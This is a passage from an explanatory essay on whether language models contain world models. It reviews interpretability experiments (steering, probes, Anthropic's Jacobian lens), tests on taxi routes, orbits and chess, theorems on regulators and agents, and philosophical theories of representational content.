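The researchers then added the vector for one relation to the residual stream at the last token, just before the model named an object's direction. The answer matched the added relation in 446 of 600 cases (74%). This included all 300 attempts for "above", "below" and "left", but only 79 out of 100 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it takes up several tokens, but this does not explain why "behind", a single word, had the lowest success rate.

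The experiment shows that these directions affect the output, but not that the model moved an object in an internal scene. Adding the "above" direction just before the model chooses a spatial word may only make that word more likely. In Othello, changing one disc altered which moves were legal on other squares. A comparable test here would change the cup's position from above the table to below it, and then ask whether the book beside the cup is higher or lower than the table.

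### A map that the model does not use

A model can also infer a layout that the prompt never states. In 2025, Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words on a 4-by-4 grid, one per square, and gave a model only a long list of words produced by walking from square to neighbouring square. As the list got longer, the activations for words on neighbouring squares became more alike, until the arrangement of the activations resembled the grid.

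One measure of the resemblance is the normalised Dirichlet energy:

energy = (sum of squared distances between neighbours) / (sum of squared distances between all pairs)

Suppose the words A, B and C are in a row and their activations lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The energy is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 4) ≈ 0.33. If the activations for B and C are swapped, the energy rises to (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.83, and the higher value means a worse match.

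*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use such a layout. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families answered correctly about 40% of the time on the 4-by-4 grid. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some exceeded 75%, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle.

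The models also had trouble with the much easier task of continuing the walk. They reliably named a valid next word when the walk was part of their own unfinished response, but often failed when it was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer. Their activations matched the grid about equally well in both cases.

In the task with the rule, Lepori and colleagues found that the activations of the same words matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. The model had encoded the layout in the walk but had not carried it over to the examples, where it was needed. They call a representation "inert" if a researcher can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response.

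They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, two leading models in 2025 that could write out their reasoning before answering. These did better than the open models when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the coordinates were stated, the Gemini models made almost no mistakes.

### What a few demonstrations change

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues reported that models do better if they first receive complete worked demonstrations. The words were names of fruits on a grid, and the rule was to move two squares to the right. Each demonstration had its own walk, examples and answer. The grid kept the same shape, but the fruits were in different places each time, so the model could not copy an earlier answer.

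Their probe gave each fruit two coordinates and predicted that two fruits were neighbours if their points were close together:

P(neighbours) = 1 / (1 + exp(distance² − β))

Here β is a learned threshold. In three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the probe recovered the layout about as well without demonstrations as with 32. Demonstrations still raised the models' accuracy on all five layouts tested, so the improvement did not come from a better internal map.

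Adding demonstrations to the prompt changed where in the activations the models encoded the map. A probe fitted on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, although the fruits kept roughly the same positions relative to one another.

To find out whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that encoded it and measured how much less likely the right answer became. They compared this with the effect of erasing random directions, keeping the size of the change the same. Erasing the map did more damage than random erasure in only one of 15 combinations of model and layout without demonstrations, but in nine with 16 demonstrations. Adding demonstrations increased the damage from erasing the map relative to random erasure in all 15 combinations, and the increase was statistically significant in 12.

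This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because in seven of the 15 cases erasing the map did less damage with demonstrations than without them. In those cases, the difference between erasing the map and random erasure shifted only because random erasure did far less damage with demonstrations. The evidence that models use the map more when given demonstrations is strongest in the largest of the three models, where erasing the map did more damage with demonstrations on every layout.

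A model can also learn a shortcut from the demonstrations. On the 4-by-4 grid, the six example pairs and the question together contain 13 of the 16 fruits, and the answer is always one of the other three. A model that has only learned to pick an unused fruit will be right a third of the time. The same shortcut could account for much of the 40% that Lepori and colleagues reported for their two-square rule, since those prompts also had six example pairs.

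Matsutani and colleagues conclude that elimination explains much, but not all, of the improvement. Shuffling the walk, which removes information about which fruits are neighbours, lowered the Qwen3 models' accuracy only slightly. It made a clear difference to newer commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, which exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations and no written reasoning. These models can evidently use the layout, but the researchers could not examine how because they had no access to the models' activations.

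### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) looks for directions that can influence what the model says, then tests what else those directions do, rather than choosing a property first and looking for it in the activations.

Suppose someone adds a tiny vector to the residual stream in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary, at that position and later ones. For small changes the effect is almost proportional to the size of the change, so a matrix can describe it. Mathematicians call this matrix a Jacobian. It differs from one text to another, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts and over positions to get one matrix for each layer:

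J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by J and then by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts. The lens also gives each token its own direction in each layer, but it can miss ideas that take more than one token to express.

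One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 model, answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but in the middle layers it was among the top words in the lens.

The researchers then exchanged "spider" for "ant". If the activation h contains an amount a of the spider direction and an amount b of the ant direction, the new activation is

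h′ = h + (b − a) v(spider) + (a − b) v(ant)

If a = 3 and b = 0.5, for instance, the new activation contains 0.5 of the spider direction and 3 of the ant direction, and is otherwise unchanged. After this change, the model's top answer was 6.

Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step like this one, swapping that step for a random alternative produced the answer matching the alternative 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs, and it is evidence against the alternative explanation that the spider direction already contains some of the direction for "8".

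The researchers also used average activations to build ordinary probe directions for unstated middle steps. Only about 10% to 15% of the variation in such a direction lay along a small set of lens directions. Swapping only that part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the rest did so on 28%. When they swapped the rest and held the lens part fixed, the figure fell to 6%. Most of a probe direction may therefore contribute little to the model's reasoning, even when the probe correctly identifies the concept.

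### One change, several answers

The researchers also tried the same swap on several questions about France. They replaced the direction for France with the one for China, without changing the text of the prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category and 12 swaps for each question. The answer that matched the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. When they doubled the strength of the swap, this rose to 101 trials, or 53%. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, so the model may have represented it in some other way.

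These success rates are modest, but the successes are better evidence of a world model than accurate decoding would be. A probe can succeed because the prompt states the fact, because word statistics contain it, or because the network has encoded something it never uses. Changing an activation just before the answer may only make a particular word more likely. These explanations don't fit the country swap well, because "China" was not the answer to any of the three questions, and the same change produced three different answers that were all correct for China. The network must have a representation of the country that several later computations can use. A world model is useful because one change to it changes the answers to many questions. The grids in Lepori and colleagues' prompts failed this kind of test, even though the language models' activations matched them well.

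Reuse does not show how rich the world model is. A table with one row per country would pass the same test, because a network can memorise each country's capital, language and continent. Arithmetic is harder to explain as memorisation. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively deeper layers, and separate interventions confirmed that the calculation depended on those layers in that order.

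A successful swap may also change only one of several representations of the same fact. In another test, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations while it processed the question. The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a well-known author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, the swap had no effect and it wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the lens for this task as well as the others.

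Line breaks gave a similar result. When the model continued a text with a fixed line width, numbers were almost absent from the lens, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. An experiment on only one of these tasks would have missed either the representation the model uses to report the count or whatever controls the line breaks.

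## Does good prediction require a coherent world model?

The experiments described so far looked for world models inside networks. A simpler argument ignores the activations and starts from performance:

1. The network predicts accurately, even in cases that were not in its training data.
2. Nothing can do this without a model of whatever produces the data.
3. Therefore the network has a model of the world.

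The first premise is often true and easy to check. The dispute is about the second, which two mathematical theorems seem to support.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators. A regulator is anything that responds to a system in order to control some outcome. In a heated building, the system might be the weather, the regulator the boiler and the outcome the indoor temperature. The theorem makes two assumptions:

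- The regulator is as successful as possible, meaning that it minimises the entropy of the outcome (how unpredictable the outcome is).
- The regulator is as simple as possible, so it doesn't vary its response when nothing is gained by it.

The response is therefore a deterministic function of the system's state, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises the result. To see why, suppose that in the same weather the boiler sometimes produces 19 degrees and sometimes 21. The outcome would be more predictable if the boiler always produced whichever temperature is more common overall, so the best regulator produces only one outcome in each state. If several responses would produce that outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

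Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system, but it can give the same value for every state. If thick walls keep a building at 20 degrees in all weather, the best and simplest boiler is one that is always off, and under the theorem it still qualifies as a model of the weather. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and concludes that a deterministic response is not meaningful evidence of a model.

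The theorem also covers less than its title suggests. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that it applies only to regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. That paper proves another version for all good regulators, but the model it guarantees may be trivial and depends partly on how an observer chooses to describe the system.

Li and colleagues, in their paper on what counts as a world model, doubt that the 1970 theorem is relevant to neural networks, because its premises rarely hold in practice. A next-token predictor also doesn't control the text it learns from. We could treat its predictions as responses and its errors as outcomes, but in the theorem the regulator can respond directly to the system's state, whereas OthelloGPT receives only the moves. The question is whether it works out the board from them.

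### What a general agent has to know

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that choose actions to reach goals. By a world model they mean estimates of the transition probabilities, which give the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and the rules never change.
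- The agent has at least two actions, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent can pursue goals with up to n steps in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between alternatives.
- For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate every transition probability p, with an error of at most

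√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and that the door closes again each time. An observer asks the agent to press the button 100 times and to choose one of two goals, either that the door opens more than k times or that it opens at most k times. The agent has to commit to a goal with its first action. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. It switches when k is about 70, so the observer can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

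If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals with 101 steps and 0.007 for goals with 10,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound for 101 steps is 0.005, which is five times p, so the agent may encode almost no information about such events.

The theorem's assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. In an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the environment's transition probabilities from these agents, and the average error shrank with longer goals at about the rate the theorem predicts.

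But the result fails for agents whose goals all end at the next step. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, its choices put no useful limits on the transition probabilities. The theorem also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

A network trained only to predict the next token has no goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. If we treat the text so far as the state, the network's output consists of estimated transition probabilities, but these describe the text and not necessarily the things it is about. A chatbot trained to carry out long tasks is closer to the agent in the theorem, though it can't observe much of its environment. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models,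 even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe.

### A table that predicts perfectly

The standard counterexample to the second premise is a lookup table that lists every possible text with the correct probabilities for the next token. It would predict perfectly but have no model of anything, because each row is independent of the others.

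The usual reply is that no such lookup table could exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. A table of feasible size could cover only a tiny share of them and would give no prediction for the rest. A network that predicts well on new texts must therefore have learned regularities.

This reply works against the table, but it doesn't show that the regularities form a model of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample using a variant of Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. A tiny predictor that keeps no record of the board can give each column a probability of one-seventh at every move, including in games it has never seen. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, its predictions are legal in more than 99% of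 positions, because columns fill up only near the end.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that a network has recovered the rules of such a domain if it correctly identifies which tokens can legally follow every legal sequence. The Connect 4 example shows that being nearly right about the next token is a much weaker achievement, since two positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before their legal moves differ.

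### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed two tests that look further ahead:

- Compression: if two sequences lead to the same state, does the network allow the same continuations after both?
- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different states, does the network find the continuations that are legal after one but not the other?

For example, going east and then north may lead to the same corner as going north and then east. If the destination is also the same, both routes should allow the same continuations. These tests need only the network's outputs. A complete lookup table would pass both tests, so passing them shows that the network's behaviour is coherent but doesn't show that it contains a world model.

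The tests were applied to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, with the street map represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route was a list of tokens giving the start, the destination and a series of compass directions. One network, with 89 million weights, was trained on the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Another, with 1.5 billion weights, was trained on random routes. The test routes used pairs of start and end points that were not in the training data.

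| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice of next direction is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression: same-state routes treated alike | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction: real differences found | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 1% of moves replaced | 69% | 99% |
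| Valid routes with 10% of moves replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 50% of moves replaced | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes with 75% of moves replaced | 0% | 74% |

Without detours, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers created detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen direction with a random legal one. The average training route had about 40 tokens, so if the test routes were similar in length, replacing 1% of moves would have left about two-thirds of the routes with no detour. A similar share stayed valid, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

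The network's low score for distinction is weaker evidence against a coherent world model. Shortest routes contain no legal turns that lead the wrong way, so training on them does not push the network to distinguish those turns from impossible ones. This does not explain its failure on compression, because the best continuation depends only on the current intersection and the destination.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes, adding a street whenever they could not explain a route without one. The maps contained streets that passed over other streets, and one labelled north-west that ran east. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random mistakes could not account for the network's map.

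However, the map they used to illustrate this came from the network trained on random routes, which still navigated successfully when half of its moves were replaced. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) overstates the result by reporting that detours made all the navigation networks fail. A network can fail the compression test and imply an impossible map but still handle detours well. The variety of routes in the training data seems to have mattered more for handling detours than a perfectly coherent map.

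The failures also depend partly on the training objective. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks to predict several tokens ahead, which makes the activations for different routes with the same future more similar. On its own, this training can also teach shortcuts that don't exist. If A leads to E through C, and B leads to E through D, the network may start to predict a step from A to D. They reduced this problem by also training the network to predict its own later activations. On small artificial street networks, the similarity between activations for routes with the same position and goal rose from 0.22 to 0.38. The method also produced more legal routes and was more robust to disturbances on the Manhattan data.

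### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

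Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, giving it the correct answer at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system. It predicted the force poorly at the remaining points.

In a larger experiment, researchers trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force in thousands of solar systems, then searched for a formula to describe its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were physically meaningless. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the answers of a simple method that was given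 the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was feasible.

This shows that accurate prediction does not require Newton's model, but it does not rule out a different one. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to two features of the original design. The first was the way it turned positions into tokens. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own randomly initialised embedding, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. In a plot of the embeddings for a circular orbit, the circle had broken into four clusters.

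They replaced the tokens with ordinary coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. The second feature was the amount of history available to the network. With 100 earlier positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes could read the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

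An approximate form of Newton's law explains the difference:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that receives only two positions has every term on the right-hand side except the acceleration, so it has to compute the acceleration, which the force determines. A network that receives a long history of positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and predict the next position along it. In these experiments, fitting an ellipse also gave better predictions because it was less sensitive to noise.

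Liu and colleagues' task was easier in one respect, since the sun had the same mass in every orbit. They also used only probes, so they didn't show that the networks relied on these quantities. But their results suggest that the original question was too narrow, because a network may have a coherent model of orbits, as Kepler did, without having the one a physicist would prefer.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

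Average accuracy can hide rare failures, so another approach is to search for them. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games, some played by people or chess programs and others consisting of random legal moves. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

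An opponent program then played against each network from 1,000 openings. It made only legal moves, and each time chose the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against networks trained on random games, it forced an illegal move in 97% to 100% of games.

The network trained for next-token prediction on 16 million human chess games from Lichess did better, making an illegal move in about 38% of games. But the figure rose to 86% when games started with 60 random moves instead of a familiar opening. In a separate comparison, an opponent that moved at random raised it from 11% to 50%. Much of the network's apparent mastery of the rules therefore depended on positions that resembled its training data.

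This standard is strict, because a single illegal move makes the whole game count as a failure. Some networks also began to fail suddenly when games ran past 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. Those failures reflect a problem with length as much as with chess.

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board representation plays no causal role in most of the networks, because choosing moves to confuse a probe for the board was a weak way of forcing illegal moves. Their evidence supports this conclusion less well, since they probed only the final layer, where the network may already have chosen its move. Karvonen changed a chess network's moves by editing its internal board representation, and Hao and Linzen's work on BERT showed how much the choice of layer can matter.

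### Do these failures apply to larger models?

These networks were small and learned only from compass directions, coordinates or chess moves, while a large language model is trained on maps, textbooks and varied descriptions of the same streets. Someone who thinks that language models have world models could therefore argue that the results don't apply to them. The 2024 study included some evidence against this argument. It tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved all the puzzles that had a single answer, but it treated two equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. The best model on that test, Qwen 1.5 110B, did so 53% of the time.

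Those models are now several generations old, and newer results are mixed. *From Word to World* (2025) gave models a description of a simulated environment and an action, and asked them to predict the result. In SciWorld, a text game about science experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time, or 73% after three examples. In a simulated online shop, where much more can happen, models reached only the mid-50s in percentage accuracy with examples. Open models trained directly on how actions change the environment reached 98% in SciWorld and 99% in a household game. So language models can learn to simulate limited worlds accurately, although the taxi networks also predicted one step ahead almost perfectly.

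*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (November 2026) tested whether five language models could write world models as working programs. For games with fixed rules, every model's programs ran. For open-ended situations, four of the five models covered only 21% to 38% of the structure in a reference version. Claude Opus 5 covered 72%, but only 45% of what it included matched the reference. Some of the mismatches may be legitimate, since there are several reasonable ways to describe the same situation. The programs may also differ from whatever the models use internally to predict text.

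Another reply is that a partial model is still a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that a model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. A map of the London Underground, for example, distorts distances but is a good guide to changing trains. This is a fair defence of a network that groups Othello boards by their legal moves. It is a weaker defence of the taxi networks, whose answers about a place can depend on the route taken to it. Even a partial map gives the same answer about a station whichever way you arrived, and the compression test detects contradictions between answers, not missing detail.

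People's mental models have gaps and contradictions too. A driver who knows a city well may draw a map of it with streets that don't meet. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell suspects that people use a mixture of abstract models and rules of thumb. But she suggests that our limited memory forces us to rely more on abstract models, whereas a large network can store an enormous number of specific rules. If she is right, the same level of performance is weaker evidence of a coherent model in a network than in a person.

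## Do the vectors represent the world or only text?

A network's internal map can be coherent but represent text rather than the world. The positions of city names in a language model's activations match the cities' geographic positions, but they also match patterns in how people write about cities. Philosophers disagree about which of these the activations represent.

The main argument that they represent the world has three premises:

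1. The network's internal states correspond in structure to some part of the world.
2. The network succeeds at its task because of that correspondence.
3. If a system succeeds by using a structural correspondence to something, it represents that thing.

If all three are true, the network represents that part of the world. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) assumes a version of the third premise for the sake of argument and looks for evidence of the other two. Williams concludes that a model trained only on text could represent the world in this way, but that further experiments are needed to find out whether any does.

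### Matching the structure of the world

A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that the relations among the states match those among the things. For example, some cells in a rat's brain each become active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. The pattern of joint activity matches the layout of the places, and in several models of navigation, rats use this pattern to find short routes.

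Language models have many correspondences of this kind, including the circle of months and the maps of places. Williams also describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard coordinate system for perceived colour. The match was modest but statistically significant.

The first premise is therefore easy to satisfy, but it proves little, because a match can be a coincidence. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. (Newman's objection is that such matches are always available.)

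Vectors can also match the world as a side effect of matching text. People tend to write about similar colours in similar contexts, so a network that tracked only the contexts would still arrange its vectors for colour words roughly as the colours are arranged.

### Which match does the network use?

A correspondence can explain the network's success only if later computation responds to the relations among the internal states. Neurons, for example, differ slightly in colour, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. Someone could match them to something outside the brain, but the match would explain nothing.

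Some relations in language models do pass this test. In a 2024 study that Williams describes, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick asked models for a country's capital. At certain layers, the model added a vector to its activation, which changed its preferred output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other prompts, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

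A closer match between the network's internal states and the world also has to improve its performance at its task, and whether it does depends on the task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and for a while hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would correctly predict what people write, even though Warsaw was no longer the capital.

Williams proposes an experiment for cases where the text and the facts differ. For example, people probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could edit a model's activations so that the step from "Australia" to "Canberra" was closer to the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw", which would improve the match with the facts. Or they could make the same edit for "Sydney", which would improve the match with the text. By doing this for many countries, they could see which kind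 of edit helped the model more.

The result is not obvious even for a model trained only to predict text, because such a model might start from the real capitals and then adjust its prediction when the writer seems bad at geography.

Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2023. They shifted two models' activations for city names towards or away from the values that a probe associated with the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at naming a city's country after shifts away from those values, and slightly better after shifts towards them. However, they didn't test whether a closer match with word statistics would have had the same effect. They also scored the answers against the facts, although both models had learned only to predict text.

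Anthropic's country swap has a similar limitation. Replacing France with China changed several answers at once, but what people write about China's capital, language and continent matches the facts, so the result doesn't show whether the vectors represent the world or only text.

### What would make a vector about Lisbon?

Suppose the activation for "Lisbon" corresponds equally well to the city's location and to the words that tend to occur near its name. If both correspondences help the network succeed, the third premise implies that the activation represents both. To choose between them, we need a theory of content, an account of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another.

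A theory of content also has to allow for mistakes. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a neural state usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong.

On an informational theory, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske required the state to make a fact certain under suitable background conditions, while others require only that it make the fact more probable. Suppose 1% of the places in a dataset are in Portugal, but 95% of those that produce a certain activation pattern are. The pattern carries information that a place is in Portugal. It also carries information that the place's name tends to occur near "Portuguese", so the theory doesn't determine whether the pattern represents the place's location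 or how its name is used in text.

The vectors don't necessarily represent only text just because text is the more direct cause of the network's weights. A city affected those weights only through what people wrote about it. But when a person looks at a city, it affects their brain only through the light that reaches their eyes, and we don't conclude that they see only patterns of light.

According to a structural theory, a system's states represent the things whose relations to each other match the relations between the states, provided the system uses the match. This theory can't settle whether the vectors represent the world or text if the two have exactly the same structure, but in practice their structures differ. Barenholtz's word vectors, which summarise word statistics, contained only a crude map of places. The deeper layers of Llama-2-7B contained a much more accurate map, so they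 match the world better than simple counts of neighbouring words do.

A sceptic can reply that the deeper layers match richer patterns in the text, such as statements about which towns are near each other. This is possible, but the more such patterns the sceptic includes, the less the dispute matters, because a summary of everything people have written about where towns are is very close to a description of their locations.

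Teleosemantic, or teleological, theories hold that a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected the state to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories are meant to explain how mental states can be about things at all, usually in purely physical terms.

*Teleosemantics*, a chapter in the book *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, gives the example of monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run up trees when they hear one call, look up at another and look down at a third. The first call means that there is a leopard, because running up a tree helps a monkey survive a leopard. The second means that there is an eagle, and the third that there is a snake. If a monkey gives the leopard call when there is no leopard, the call is false.

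Whether the Lisbon vector represents the city or only text depends on why training produced it. It may be about words if training favoured it for helping the model predict words, or about the city if training favoured it for helping the model give true answers about Lisbon. Two networks with identical weights could therefore represent different things because they were trained differently.

Given a theory of what a vector should track, researchers can test whether a wrong answer comes from a false representation. Millière and Buckner describe such a test for grammatical number, and it could also work for the locations of cities. If a model's answer puts Lisbon in Spain because of a false representation, a probe should also place Lisbon there, and moving the activation to the correct position should correct the answer.

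### The case that language models meet every condition

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, try to avoid the choice between theories. They argue that language models meet the conditions set by all the leading ones:

- Information: probes can read facts from the activations, such as the state of an Othello board.
- Causal power: changing those activations changes the output.
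- Familiar reasoning: internal states should affect behaviour roughly as beliefs do. When GPT-4 judged whether an object was a mop, the object's structure and how someone used it mattered more than why someone had made it. People's judgements follow the same pattern.
- Structure: relations among the internal states should mirror relations in the world. After seeing examples that paired reds with numerical colour values, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could predict the values for blues.
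- Selection: training keeps weights that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms survive. The changes are not random, as mutations are, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes no difference.

They conclude there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open exactly what the models represent and whether the models have beliefs and desires.

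The main weakness of this case is that its evidence comes from different networks. Some state in OthelloGPT has causal power, and GPT-3 handles colours in a structured way, but these findings don't show that any one state meets all five conditions. The experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-4 also tested only what the models wrote, so they don't identify any internal state.

Othello is also a poor test of whether a network represents the world or only text. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that its rules are essentially a kind of language in which only some moves are grammatical. The list of moves completely determines the board position, so a sceptic can describe that position as a complicated property of the text.

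They argue, reasonably, that a model need not meet every condition perfectly, as some sceptics demand, because the conditions come in degrees. Even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent, and on this view a language model meets them more fully.

### What training selects for

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) accepts the teleosemantic approach for the sake of argument but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It argues that the vectors of a network trained only to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics. On this view, fine-tuning, the further training that turns such a network into a chatbot, shifts what the vectors represent towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's ratings of the model's answers.

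The claim about prediction is plausible because the training penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the next token, not on whether the text is true. If a web page says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that predicts "Sydney" gets a lower penalty than one that predicts "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital.

But a part of a system can have a more specific function than the whole. Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, yet the function of the heart is to pump blood, because that is how it helps the animal survive. Similarly, a vector could have the function of tracking where cities are, if that is how it helps the network predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point that physics textbooks would be easier to predict with some grasp of physics. Experiments like the one Williams proposes could test whether a given vector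 helps in this way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how vectors computed from text could be about anything beyond it. Their question updates the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary written in that language can only get from one word to another, never to the things the words refer to.

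Millière and Buckner explain that the proposed solution depends on fine-tuning. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences. Its scores then guide further training of the language model. If people prefer accurate answers, training favours internal states that help produce them, and those states acquire the function of representing the world. On this account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world.

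*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* objects that people reward what they believe. If most raters think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney". The vector behind that answer would then correctly represent what people believe rather than misrepresent Australia.

However, developers often ask raters to favour honest answers, and raters can look up the facts. When they do, a true answer gets a better score because it is true. The distinction between belief and fact also matters less when the reward comes from running a program or checking a calculation, since nobody's opinion affects the score, but these methods can't check facts about cities.

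Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models at all. The theory became credible by explaining animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects language models for producing acceptable language. On this view, the models' connection to the world derives from the people who rate them.

This objection may also rule out beliefs that we normally accept people have. A pupil who has never left Europe learns the capital of Australia from a teacher, who approves of the right answer and corrects the wrong one. The pupil's connection to Canberra is borrowed too, but we don't usually doubt that the pupil has a belief about the city. Cojocariu could answer that the pupil already knows what a city is from direct contact with other places, while a model trained only on text has no such contact to build on.

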